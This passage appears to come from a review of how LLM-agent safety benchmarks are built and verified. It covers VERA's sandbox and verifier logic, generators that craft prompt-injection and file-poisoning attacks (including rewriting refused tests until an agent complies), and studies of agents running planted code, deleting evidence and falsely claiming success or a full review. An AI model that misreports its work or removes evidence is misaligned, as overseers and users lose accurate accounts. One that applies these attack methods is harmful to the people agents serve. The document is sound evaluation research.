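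Feng and colleagues report results for every pair of broad groups from different trees. There are 8 groups of risks, 11 of methods and 10 of environments, which form 278 such pairs. However, an average pair of a risk group and a method group contains about 108 pairs of leaves and only 18 scenarios.

Group coverage is informative if the leaves in a group behave alike. Kuhn and colleagues call such groups equivalence classes, meaning that a system that handles one value correctly should handle the others correctly too. This is often reasonable for numbers, as a thermostat that works at 20 degrees probably works at 21. It is much less clear that an agent that resists one kind of prompt injection will resist the rest, and VERA groups attacks by how papers describe them instead of how agents respond to them.

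VERA therefore samples combinations and does not guarantee that every pair of values is tested together. Choosing different factors could provide that guarantee with fewer tests. *M³-Test* (2026) illustrates this for systems that answer questions about images. If a tester uses only two factors, image variant and text variant, covering all pairs means running every combination. Splitting each variant into a family and a level allows a smaller set of tests, though it covers only simpler interactions. A tester could similarly split each VERA method into, say, its pretext, disguise and number of steps. The 77 methods might then reduce to a few factors with a handful of values each.

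### Would the guarantee hold for agents?

Full pairwise coverage would take about six times as many scenarios as VERA-Bench has. Testing three variants of each scenario would take 28,644 runs per agent, or about 4.4 billion input tokens if every run used VERA's median of 155,000. A large developer could afford that.

However, the classical guarantee assumes that the same test always gives the same result, which is not true for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that an agent's score on a coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was used. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the generated text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in web applications, one of three runs on the same task scored zero while the other two went very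 differently.

*Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) proposes requiring each combination to appear at least λ times instead of once. If a pair of risk and method leads to a violation in one run out of ten, like the leak in the earlier example, λ runs will all miss it with probability 0.9^λ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the violation, a tester needs λ = 29. For all 9,548 pairs, that means 276,892 runs in each variant, nearly as many as running every combination of leaves once. The result is still useful, but it is only a statement about probability and no longer rules anything out.

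Repeating a test also can't make up for labels that don't fully specify it. In the microwave example, "high" and "20 minutes" fully specify what the tester enters, but "data leakage, prompt injection, code hosting" describes a huge class of possible tests, and the goal composer writes only one of them. A different repository or a more plausible pretext might change the outcome under the same labels. VERA's test driver also adapts its messages to the agent's replies, so two runs of the same test case can contain different attacks.

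Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have few values. An agent in a long conversation meets neither condition. One system in their comparison does resemble an agent, the Remote Agent, which planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Pairwise tests found over 80% of the bugs that made its plans incorrect or stopped it from finding a plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

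The cause of a failed test is also harder to find for an agent than for ordinary software, where an engineer can test each suspect combination in turn. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* warns that nondeterministic environments do not support this adaptive strategy, since a second test may pass by luck. A leak confirmed in VERA is real, but it may not have been caused by the risk, method and environment on the test's label.

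Other tests depend less on exact repetition. Huo and colleagues point to metamorphic testing, which checks relations that should hold between runs. For example, an agent that keeps a key secret should still do so after someone renames the repository. With enough runs under each name, a tester can compare how often the agent leaks the key, even if no single run is repeatable.

Testers can also measure coverage by what agents do in tests instead of by what testers put in. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes five such measures. The simplest is the number of tools the agent used across all runs divided by the number available, so an agent that used three of its ten tools would score 0.3. But a single trivial call counts as much as thorough use, so a high score doesn't mean that the tests would find a dangerous use of a tool. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which generates extra cases to audit existing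 benchmarks, kept finding new unsafe patterns as its budget grew, though at a slowing rate.

### Three other generators

SAGE, SIRAJ and AutoRedClaw also use language models to write tests, but they differ from VERA in what they vary and in where the environment comes from.

| | What the generator varies | Source of the environment | How the outcome is decided | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA | Risk, method, environment | A fixed set of services, which a model fills | Generated program | 1,600 |
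| SAGE | Expert examples of 16 kinds of failure | Simulated tools for each scenario | LLM judge, plus a count of forbidden tool calls | 1,072 |
| SIRAJ | Outcome, tool path, source of the risk | Existing toolkits, with content written for each test | LLM judge | 1,920 |
| AutoRedClaw | Risk, strategy, stage of attack, file under attack | Files and web pages written for each task | Generated conditions on the final state | 330 |

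**SAGE** relies most on people. For each subcategory, experts supplement their seven scenarios with a specification of the failure, the limits of the agent's authority, the safe and risky courses of action, and the kind of pressure the user applies. GPT-5.4 uses the scenarios and specification to write 100 candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 scores them, and the pipeline selects 60 while limiting how many share a domain, theme or type of tool. Each of the 16 subcategories therefore has 67 scenarios, for a total of 1,072.

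In one scenario, a building is listed in a summary as having passed all its inspections, but the records show that the fire-safety inspection is still pending. The user presses the agent to close the permit anyway. VERA would have trouble generating this test from its trees, because the agent would fail by trusting a convenient summary over the records, and the pressure comes from an ordinary impatient colleague.

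Jia and colleagues had two annotators rate 160 of the generated scenarios for correct labelling, realism and tool design, and 95.9% of the ratings were passes. This is a better check than any reported for VERA, but it has two weaknesses. The team took the first ten scenarios in each subcategory in the order the filter left them, so the sample may favour high-scoring ones. The annotators also gave 13 failing ratings and disagreed on 13 scenarios, so they never both failed the same one. Their 91.9% agreement is no better than chance would produce when failures are this rare.

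Some scenarios are also debatable as safety tests. In one, an assistant has to recommend cheap headsets for a support team. The user then says that reliability and a professional appearance matter and asks for the stronger brand. The judge labels the run unsafe because the assistant complies, though many people would say it was following instructions.

**SIRAJ**, which derives harmful outcomes from an agent's own tools, has a model propose six outcomes for each risk category and write five tests for each outcome. The model sees its earlier tests for the same outcome and has to choose a different sequence of tool calls or a different source of the risk (the user or the environment). Zhou and colleagues found that this raised the number of distinct tool paths among the 30 tests per agent and category to 28.4, from 18.3 when the model wrote tests without seeing the others. Agent-SafetyBench,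 a fixed benchmark, has 5.8 paths, but most of that gap comes from SIRAJ having more tests, because its figure fell to 6.6 when they cut its tests to the same total number. These counts cover the paths that the tests anticipate, and the agent may take others.

SIRAJ then rewrites any test that the agent refuses, up to three times, while keeping the intended harm and tool path. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, rewrites based on records of its earlier attempts succeeded on 45.6% of the tests it had first refused, compared with 34.2% for independent rewrites. However, the final tests are fitted to one agent, so if two agents face different rewrites, a difference in their scores reflects both the agents and the rewrites.

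**AutoRedClaw** first writes an ordinary task and an attack, and then builds only the files and web pages that they need. This reverses the usual order. VERA, for example, starts with a fixed set of services and discards goals that those services cannot support. For an invoice-processing task, AutoRedClaw has a model write invoices with plausible dates and amounts. For a webmail task, the model writes the pages and a small server that records what the agent sends. Adding a new kind of service therefore doesn't require an engineer, but a model's imitation of a mail service may differ from a real one in ways that affect the agent.

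The framework combines 9 risks with 12 attack strategies, which gives 108 pairs. It counts the combinations it has already produced and steers the generator towards underrepresented ones. Its 330-case benchmark covers 100 of the 108 pairs, or 93%. Its categories are much broader than those behind VERA's 16.8%, so it is fairer to compare the 93% with VERA's coverage of its top-level risk and method groups, where VERA covers all 88 pairs.

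AutoRedClaw also has checks that VERA lacks or does not describe. It rejects a case if the agent would never come across the malicious text during its task, or if the condition for a successful attack holds at the start. For instance, if the attack is to delete a file that doesn't exist, an agent that does nothing would seem to have deleted it.

In a final check, AutoRedClaw runs each case on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and accepts it if the attack succeeds. This shows that the attack is possible, but it also fills the benchmark with attacks that are known to work. Attack success rates on the benchmark therefore don't measure the share of all plausible attacks that would succeed.

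The final check also gives a rough measure of how much an agent varies between runs. Li and colleagues later ran the benchmark on the same combination of OpenClaw and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attacks that try to plant instructions in the agent's lasting files succeeded in 81.3% of cases, and attacks that start from already poisoned files succeeded in 90.7%. If all these cases had passed the check, as the procedure implies, about one in five of the first kind and one in eleven of the second failed when run again on the same agent.

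## Running the agent and deciding the outcome from records

A finished test case consists of a goal, a setup script and a verifier. In its third stage, VERA starts an agent, exchanges messages with it, records what it does and decides whether the violation happened.

### Sandbox, adapters and gateway

VERA runs each test in its own sandbox, a closed set of programs that it starts afresh for that run. The sandbox has 12 containers, each of which runs a piece of software as if it had a computer to itself. They include the agent, the tool gateway and five backend services that Feng and colleagues host themselves: Mailpit for email, Gitea for code, Blnk for payments, Databag for instant messages and SearXNG for web search. They don't say what the remaining containers hold, though some are probably databases for the services. The agent reaches the services through 72 tool functions. Because the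 services run inside the sandbox, a verifier can query the mail server directly for the messages it holds.

A fresh sandbox also stops one run from affecting the next. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed 200 pairs of scripted runs in which the first run asked a service to save a value. When both runs shared the service, the first run changed the second run's score in all 150 pairs where the service saved the value after a delay and in none of the other 50. When each run had its own storage, this never happened. They also cite a report from the UK AI Security Institute about an agent that left instructions and files that later test runs found and used.

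Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes differ in how they start, exchange messages, call tools and store transcripts. VERA has an adapter for each framework, which delivers the messages, connects the tools and converts the framework's events into a common format. The adapter doesn't change how the framework plans or acts, so testers can run the same case on all four.

AutoRedClaw's adapters have more to translate, because Li and colleagues let each agent use its built-in tools. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its long-term memory file in its main folder and reads files with a tool called "read", while Nanobot keeps the memory file in a subfolder and calls the tool "read_file". Li and colleagues chose this design because assistants like these usually work through a command line or a browser (by opening Gmail's website, for instance) and less often through dedicated functions like VERA's 72.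 VERA's uniform tools make frameworks easier to compare, but its tests are less like how people use these assistants.

Every call to one of the 72 functions passes through the tool gateway. VERA records a conversation of *n* turns as

τ = ⟨uᵢ, ⟨aᵢⱼ, fᵢⱼ, f̃ᵢⱼ⟩, rᵢ⟩, for i = 1, …, n

Here uᵢ is the user's message in turn *i*, aᵢⱼ is the agent's *j*th tool call in that turn, fᵢⱼ is the true result, f̃ᵢⱼ is the result the agent saw, and rᵢ is the agent's reply. The two results differ only in tests with poisoned tool results, where the gateway can add text before or after the true result or replace it.

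Storing both the tool's actual result and the result the agent saw helps a tester tell a false report from an honest mistake. Suppose the mail server rejects a message, but the gateway replaces the rejection with a confirmation. If the agent then says that it sent the message, this is an honest mistake, because its claim matches the confirmation it received.

An agent's own transcript would be a poor substitute for this log. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents, and two of them rewrote their transcripts in bypass mode. All three accepted a forged transcript entry as a real user message when they resumed a session.

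However, the gateway can log only the calls that pass through it. A coding agent such as Claude Code also has a built-in shell. If the agent used that shell to send an email, the gateway's log would stay empty and only the mail server would have a record of the message. Feng and colleagues say that the gateway handles all tool calls, but they don't say whether they disabled or rerouted the built-in tools.

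### A user who adapts

The test driver is the language model that plays the user. Before the run, it reads the test case and the descriptions of the available tools and writes a plan. In the attacked variants, it begins with a legitimate task so that the later, harmful requests have a plausible context. In each turn, it chooses

(uᵢ, Jᵢ) = π(σ, cᵢ)

where π is the driver's policy, σ is the test case and cᵢ is everything the driver has gathered so far, including the conversation, the tool calls and its own estimate of progress. Its choice consists of the next message uᵢ and, if the test includes poisoned tool results, a set of rules Jᵢ that tell the gateway which results to alter.

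After the agent has acted, the driver receives an observation:

oᵢ = ⟨rᵢ, Lᵢ, Δsᵢ⟩

This contains the agent's reply rᵢ, the new entries in the gateway log Lᵢ and a summary of changes in the environment Δsᵢ. If the reply and the log disagree, the driver relies on the log.

When the driver asks about the failed build, the agent might answer from the build log without opening the configuration file that contains the payment key. A fixed script might then go on to its next line, and the agent would pass the test without ever having had the key. VERA's driver can see from the gateway log that the agent never read the file and steer the conversation towards it. The driver can also reword a refused request, divide the task differently if the agent uses an unexpected tool, or move the injected text if the agent hasn't come across it.

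The driver stops when it has the evidence it was looking for, when it reaches its turn limit (ten by default), or when it judges that more conversation is unlikely to change the outcome. A run without a violation therefore shows only that this driver didn't elicit one before it stopped. A stronger model might have elicited one within the same limit, and a real attacker could keep trying.

### Which evidence comes first

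Once the conversation ends, the verifier decides the outcome while the sandbox is still running. Feng and colleagues rank its three sources of evidence by how hard they are to manipulate:

V_g(τ, s_T) = V_state(s_T) ▷ V_tool(τ) ▷ V_resp(τ)

V_state checks the final environment state, V_tool checks the tool record, and V_resp checks the agent's replies. The expression *a* ▷ *b* means "use *a* if it is defined for this goal, otherwise use *b*".

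State comes before the tool record because a tool call shows what the agent tried to do, and the attempt may have failed. The agent's text comes last because the agent can write anything. The verifier uses the text only if the text itself is the harm, for instance if the agent discloses a password.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a model writes verifiers for ordinary tasks. These verifiers also check the environment first, comparing its state before and after the run where they can, and use the trajectory only for what the state cannot show. The researchers chose this order because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did.

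The comparison with the starting state matters most for deletions. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gave a language model read-only access to the environment after a run and asked it to look for harm. In one case, the model couldn't tell whether the agent had deleted a file or the file had never existed, because it had no record of the starting state. VERA's formula also refers only to the final state, but a VERA verifier can avoid this problem by naming the files that the setup script created.

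The weak point of VERA's rule is the word "defined". A state check is defined if a program can look for the goal in the environment, even if it doesn't find it. If the state check returns 0, the verdict is 0, and the rule doesn't require the verifier to look at the tool record.

### Four endings for one payment key

Suppose the goal is to get the assistant to reveal the payment key *k* to someone outside the company. A verifier could contain these checks:

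- State: does the mail server hold a message to an outside address that contains *k*?
- Tools: does the gateway log contain a call to send *k* to an outside address, with a true result showing that the server accepted it?
- Text: does *k* appear in one of the agent's replies?

The run could end in any of these ways:

| What the agent did | State | Tools | Text | Verdict under VERA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
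| Claimed to have refused, but sent the key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claimed to have sent the key, but did not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revealed the key only in its reply | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sent the key and then deleted the message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule works well when the agent's words contradict its actions. A judge that read only the closing message would probably mark the false refusal as safe and the empty boast as a leak, but the mail server settles both. (False claims of success are common enough that several experiments have measured them.)

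When the key appears only in the agent's reply, the verdict depends on how the composer wrote the goal. In VERA's attacked variants the user is the attacker, so showing the user the key is a leak. If the goal is "reveal the key in conversation", there is nothing to check on the mail server, so the text check applies and the verdict is 1. But if the goal covers any disclosure to an outsider and the verifier has a check for email, that state check decides the verdict. It returns 0 because no email contained the key, so the leak in the reply is not counted.

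The deleted message is a more serious problem because a better-worded goal doesn't fix it. The key has left the company, and the gateway log contains both the call that sent it and the call that deleted the message, but the final state contains neither. With a real mail provider, the recipient would still have a copy, but a test server may keep all mail in one place, where deleting the message would remove the only copy. Feng and colleagues don't say whether their email functions allow this.

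The simplest fix is to return 1 if either the state check or the tool check finds a leak. Failed attempts needn't cause false alarms, because VERA's gateway stores the true result of each call and the tool check can ignore rejected messages. Setia and colleagues also recommend flagging a run if either the final state or the trajectory shows harm, although this caused more false alarms in their study.

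VERA allows such a repair, since a verifier can read anything in the trajectory and the final state. The model that writes a verifier for a particular case may well combine the two, but the published rule doesn't require it to.

### Code that ran and left no trace

Agents sometimes remove the evidence that a final-state check would need. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, using an old weakness of the Python programming language called module shadowing. Python programs often begin by importing modules, which are files of ready-made code. Python may look for a module in the current folder before the standard library. If an attacker has put a file with the same name in that folder, Python runs the attacker's file. That file can then load the real module, so the program works normally and the user notices nothing.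 Unlike prompt injection, module shadowing doesn't involve any text that tries to persuade the model.

Yang and colleagues put a data file and a planted module in a folder and asked an agent, in one sentence, to process the data. The planted code only wrote a marker file. In the direct condition, the planted module replaced one that programs for such a task usually import by name. In the indirect condition, it replaced one that another library loads in the background. They tested each of 15 models three times in each condition, for a total of 90 trials.

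A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every file that was created, changed, renamed or deleted. Yang and colleagues counted the planted code as having run only if both this log and the agent's command history confirmed it.

The code ran in 62 of the 90 trials: 23 of 45 in the direct condition and 39 of 45 in the indirect one. In 45 of those 62 trials, it ran again at a later step. GPT-6 Astra was the only model for which the code did not run in any of its six trials.

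Reading the planted file was not enough to prevent this. Agents inspected the file before any execution in 80 trials, and the code ran in 59 of those. Spotting the shadowing itself went with better results, but the code still ran in 10 of the 29 trials where an agent had explicitly described the mechanism beforehand. In three of these, it first ran because the agent was deliberately testing it. In another case, Qwen3.8-Max wrote that it should not run the file and then used a library that loaded it. The code never ran in the 25 trials where the agent took an effective precaution, such as starting Python from a different folder every time, and it always ran in the 40 trials without any precaution. (Yang and colleagues observed these precautions and did not assign them, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap.)

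The agents' reports and the final state of the folder were both poor guides to what had happened in the 62 trials:

| Evidence | What it showed | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's final report | No mention of the problem | 49 |
| | Mentioned the problem, without denying that the code ran | 10 |
| | Mentioned the problem and denied that the code ran | 3 |
| Marker file at the end | Still there | 52 |
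| | Overwritten | 4 |
| | Deleted | 6 |

In the three trials with a denial, the independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. In the trial with 19, GLM-5.3 reported that the file had never run. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent expressed some awareness of the risk at some point, so at least 33 agents noticed something and left it out of their final report.

A verifier that checked for the original marker at the end of the run would have missed 10 of the 62 executions (16%). One that accepted any file at that location would have missed six, and would also have raised a false alarm in a trial where the planted code never ran, because the agent had saved its own report there. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced the marker with a summary of its task after the code had run. Agents may therefore destroy evidence while tidying up or saving their work, and the study doesn't show that any of them meant to hide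 what had happened.

VERA's rule would have the same weakness here, since a check for the marker is a clearly defined state check. Falling back on the tool record would help less than it does with the deleted email. Sending an email that contains the key is logged as a tool call, but the planted code ran as a side effect of an ordinary command to run Python and need not appear in that command. Yang and colleagues could determine what had happened because they had a log of file changes.

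The exact rates may not carry over to other settings, because the study used one minimal agent framework, a machine without network access and three trials per model in each condition. Some agents also suspected that they were being tested. These limits don't affect the main point about evidence, because a single deleted marker is enough to show that the final state can be misleading.

### Recording what happens along the way

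*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a coding-agent safety benchmark unrelated to VERA, uses a different rule. Any verified harm makes the run unsafe, whatever the agent refuses or completes afterwards. The benchmark's checks read the final state as well as event records, such as the log of a server that receives stolen data. In the paper's example, an agent installs a software package containing hidden code that sends the user's credentials to a stranger. The agent's trajectory may show only an installation command and a success message, but the stranger's server (a harmless stand-in in the benchmark) records the credentials arriving.

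A tester can also reconstruct intermediate states from the tool record. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reapplies a shopping assistant's successful tool results in order to recover the contents of the cart after every change. The same method would show that the assistant's email was on the server after one call and gone after another. It works only for changes made through logged tools, so it would not have recovered the marker in the module-shadowing study.

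*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison. A run passes only if the changes between the starting and final states match the approved, irreversible operations that the log records as successful, operation for operation and target for target. The run fails if a change is missing from the log or a logged operation has no visible effect. For example, if an agent sent an email and then deleted it, the log would have two entries but the server would have no message, so the run would fail. But an agent that created a temporary file and properly deleted it would fail for the same reason. The comparison is therefore better for choosing which runs to inspect than for deciding which ones were harmful.

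A verifier can also reach the wrong verdict by checking too early. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, a service confirmed each request at once but saved the value 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. A check made as soon as the run ended found the value in none of 150 runs, while a check that waited for the service to finish found it in all 150. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays, so the result shows that the error can happen but not how often it does. Setia and colleagues encountered the problem by accident when their model inspected the environment before a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, had any effect.

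VERA's verifiers also run soon after the conversation ends, and Feng and colleagues mention no waiting period. This is probably harmless for a message that the mail server stores immediately. It is riskier for goals like the "unauthorized scheduled action" from the earlier illustration, where the agent schedules a job to forward the user's mail every night. A verifier can detect this if it looks for the scheduled job, but not if it looks for forwarded mail, which won't exist until the job runs. Casheekar and Tangirala suggest listing the operations that are still open when a run ends and calling the outcome unresolved until each one has finished or can no longer change the result.

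### When the driver reports failure

VERA doesn't run the verifier after every test. The driver first reports whether it thinks the attack succeeded. If it reports success, the verifier has to confirm this before VERA records a violation. If it reports failure, VERA records 0 without running the verifier. Writing *d* for the driver's report (1 for success, 0 for failure), the recorded outcome is

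y = d × V_g(τ, s_T)

Feng and colleagues introduced the rule to stop the driver from reporting violations that never happened, and it should do that well. But under this rule, VERA also records a run as safe when the driver misses the harm. If an agent leaks the key in 40 of 100 runs and the driver detects 30 of the leaks, VERA would report an attack success rate of 30% instead of 40%, even with a perfect verifier.

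The driver receives the gateway log and a summary of changes in the environment, so it should detect an agent that sends the key but claims to have refused. It is more likely to miss a delayed effect or a leak through an unexpected channel, such as the calendar invitation that Owiredu-Ashley found in AgentDojo. These misses could also distort comparisons between agents. If one agent leaks by email and another by calendar invitation, a driver watching for email leaks will make the second agent look safer.

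Checking the successes is enough to catch an overoptimistic driver, so that goal doesn't explain why VERA skips the failures. Saving time or compute is unlikely to be the reason, because running the short verifier program takes little of either compared with a conversation of up to ten turns, and the sandbox is still running. A better argument for the rule, which Feng and colleagues don't make, is that requiring the driver to agree filters out some of the false alarms a faulty verifier would raise if it ran on every test. A tester could keep that benefit by running the verifier every time, storing both verdicts and having a person review the disagreements. Feng, Xiong and colleagues did something similar while building V³AST-Bench. They compared each run's trajectory with the program's verdict and reviewed the program's evidence checks if the two disagreed.

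VERA's outcome is also always 0 or 1, so there is no separate category for a run with missing evidence. In V³AST-Bench, such a run is "unresolved" and earns no credit for safety. Zhang, Bai and colleagues similarly tell the model that writes a verifier to declare a requirement unchecked if the available evidence can't show whether the agent met it.

### Consistent but wrong

Feng and colleagues emphasize that each verifier is a deterministic program, so it always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, unlike an LLM judge. But that verdict can still be wrong. An LLM judge's random errors partly cancel out over many runs, whereas a faulty verifier misjudges every run that triggers the fault, for every agent, and repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem.

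*VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of verifiers written by models, describes a verifier that GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote for a banking task. The verifier included a list of the tool calls an agent was allowed to make. The list left out a permitted read-only query, so the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The model's tests for its verifier left out the same query, so they never confirmed that the verifier would accept a complete, correct solution.

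When a check in a safety test overlooks a possibility, it usually misses harm. Setia and colleagues describe a check that looks for a stolen file at one destination and finds nothing when the agent saves the file under another name. They say that having a model write such checks, as VERA does, "scales their route-specificity rather than removing it". A model writing 1,600 verifiers might overlook the same route a person would, such as leaking a key through a calendar invitation, and repeat the omission in hundreds of them.

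VERA regenerates a verifier that fails because of a syntax error or because it expects tool calls in the wrong format, but not one that runs without errors and checks the wrong place. Veritas also tries each new verifier on an attempt known to be wrong, such as an environment where nobody has done any work, and writes a new verifier if that attempt is accepted. The reference verifiers in VerifierBench had to pass a broader set of tests, which included correct solutions, incorrect solutions and correct solutions that differ from the expected one. The team also altered one check in each verifier and required the verdict on at least one test case to change, because otherwise the tests would not show whether that check worked.

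Feng and colleagues could test VERA's verifiers in the same way without running an agent. For the payment key, short scripts could email the key to an outsider, post it in a public comment, send it in encoded form, or send it and then delete the message. Other scripts could answer the contractor without including the key, or do nothing at all. The verifier should return 1 for every script that leaks the key and 0 for the rest. Researchers have begun to measure how often generated verifiers fail such tests.

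Someone who later finds a faulty verifier may also want to correct its old verdicts. For each run, Feng and colleagues release the attack plan, the tool log, the conversation and the verifier, but they list no copy of the final environment state. A corrected tool check could run on the released log, but a corrected state check would require reconstructing the state from that log or running the agent again, and the agent might behave differently in the new run.

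## Experiments that compare agents' reports with what they did

VERA's verifiers consult an agent's own statements last. This precaution matters more if agents often make false claims. Several groups have measured how often they do by comparing what agents say at the end of a task with a database, a tool record or the state of a simulated house.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, give a compact definition. Let Φ(τ, g) be 1 if the trajectory τ shows that the agent achieved the goal *g*, and 0 otherwise. Let Φ(R, g) be 1 if someone who read only the final report R would conclude that it had. The report overstates the work when

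Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Guo and colleagues call it deception only when an agent's report implies success and the trajectory shows failure. Their definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

### Claims that the database contradicts

Suppose an airline's assistant tells a customer that it has changed her reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database shows neither. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani looked for it in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service and compares the final database with the expected one. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

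The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36%) the closing message claimed success, and in 753 (44%) the agent admitted failure, handed the customer to a human or asked whether to proceed. The other 361 were ambiguous. The split varied by domain:

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
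| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These figures are shares of failed runs. A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" doesn't know whether the run failed, so she needs to know how often such claims are false. If every successful retail run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of retail claims would be false. If some successful runs ended without such a claim, the share would be higher.

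Advani labelled the closing messages using two lists of phrases. One contains claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "has been", and the other contains phrases such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message matches only the list of completion claims. This method agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 runs (Cohen's kappa 0.86), but the sample left out the ambiguous runs.

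The method does not check whether each claim is false. An agent that cancels the wrong booking and writes "your booking has been cancelled" has made a mistake but reported its action accurately. The human annotators saw the whole run and could catch some of these cases. But an error in the benchmark's expected answer would also make a true claim count as a false success, as could happen with the airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found.

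The share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at about 30% to 35%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

The low figure for telecom suggests that independent checking helps. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and check the result, so if the agent wrongly claims to have fixed a phone, the customer may soon correct it. The choice of phrases doesn't explain the gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be only 21%. However, telecom is the only domain in the comparison where the customer can check, it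 has just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways. Isolating the effect of checking would require running the same tasks with and without the customer's ability to check.

Advani's highest overall figure for a benchmark, 75.8%, comes from AppWorld, in which coding agents manage simulated email, shopping and payment accounts. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so the label doesn't depend on how anyone interprets their prose. But the figure covers only some of the failures:

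- The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all much older than the models in the tau2-bench runs.
- Advani kept only the two agent designs, out of four, that ever wrote "fail".
- Advani also excluded runs that ended without a status. The two designs had 1,042 of these, and counting them as failures would lower the 75.8% to about 49%.

Among the selected runs, agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71%) were false. The share is so high partly because the older models failed most of the tasks. The exclusions make sense if the question is what agents say when they assess their own work, but the 71% isn't a failure rate for current agents.

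### Reviews of files the agent never opened

An agent can also finish a task but misdescribe how it did so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduce OverclaimBench, in which agents are asked to review a set of files and say how they scoped the review. The five tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a check before a software release, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a programming team's next few weeks. Each has 100 to 519 files that count towards the score. All the tasks are feasible, and the files fit in the context window of every proprietary model tested.

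Smyth and colleagues ran eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

They used the tool results to measure what the agents read. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in a tool result requested by the main agent or by a subagent (a second agent to which the main agent hands part of the work). Seeing the file's name or path wasn't enough. This standard is generous, since a search that returns one such line counts as touching the whole file. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

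Even by this standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's reply and saved report with the list of untouched files. It judged the agent's reporting misleading in 622 of the 774 runs (80.4%), because the agent either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that it had left files untouched.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
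|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not say so | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Some reports greatly overstated what the agent had read. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports made no false claim but left out the gap in the review, which was often subtler. GPT-5.6-terra, for example, truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Models also differed in how their reports misled. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews and silently omitted the gap in none. For Grok-4.6, the figures were 10% and 66%.

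Smyth and colleagues tested whether an agent can do a good review without opening every file. They planted one to four defects in each task and recorded which lines an agent had to read to identify each one. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the necessary lines and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

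The false claim did not cause those missed defects. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so admitting a gap did not mean an agent had been more thorough, but users of those agents knew to look further. The mix of tasks also differs between the rows of the table, so the miss rates are hard to compare exactly.

To check the judge, Smyth and colleagues had it label every incomplete run eight more times. All eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether the agent had made a false claim or kept silent. This shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was correct, though comparing a short statement with a list of files is easier than judging a whole trajectory.

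A more important limit is the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and scattered partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% figure applies to long, tedious reviews and is not an estimate for ordinary work.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Guo and colleagues gave agents impossible tasks and checked whether the agents said they were impossible. For example, they disabled the tool for reading files, supplied a file that didn't contain the answer, or asked for a document that doesn't exist online. They wrote 200 tasks of five types and gave them to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 judged the final responses.

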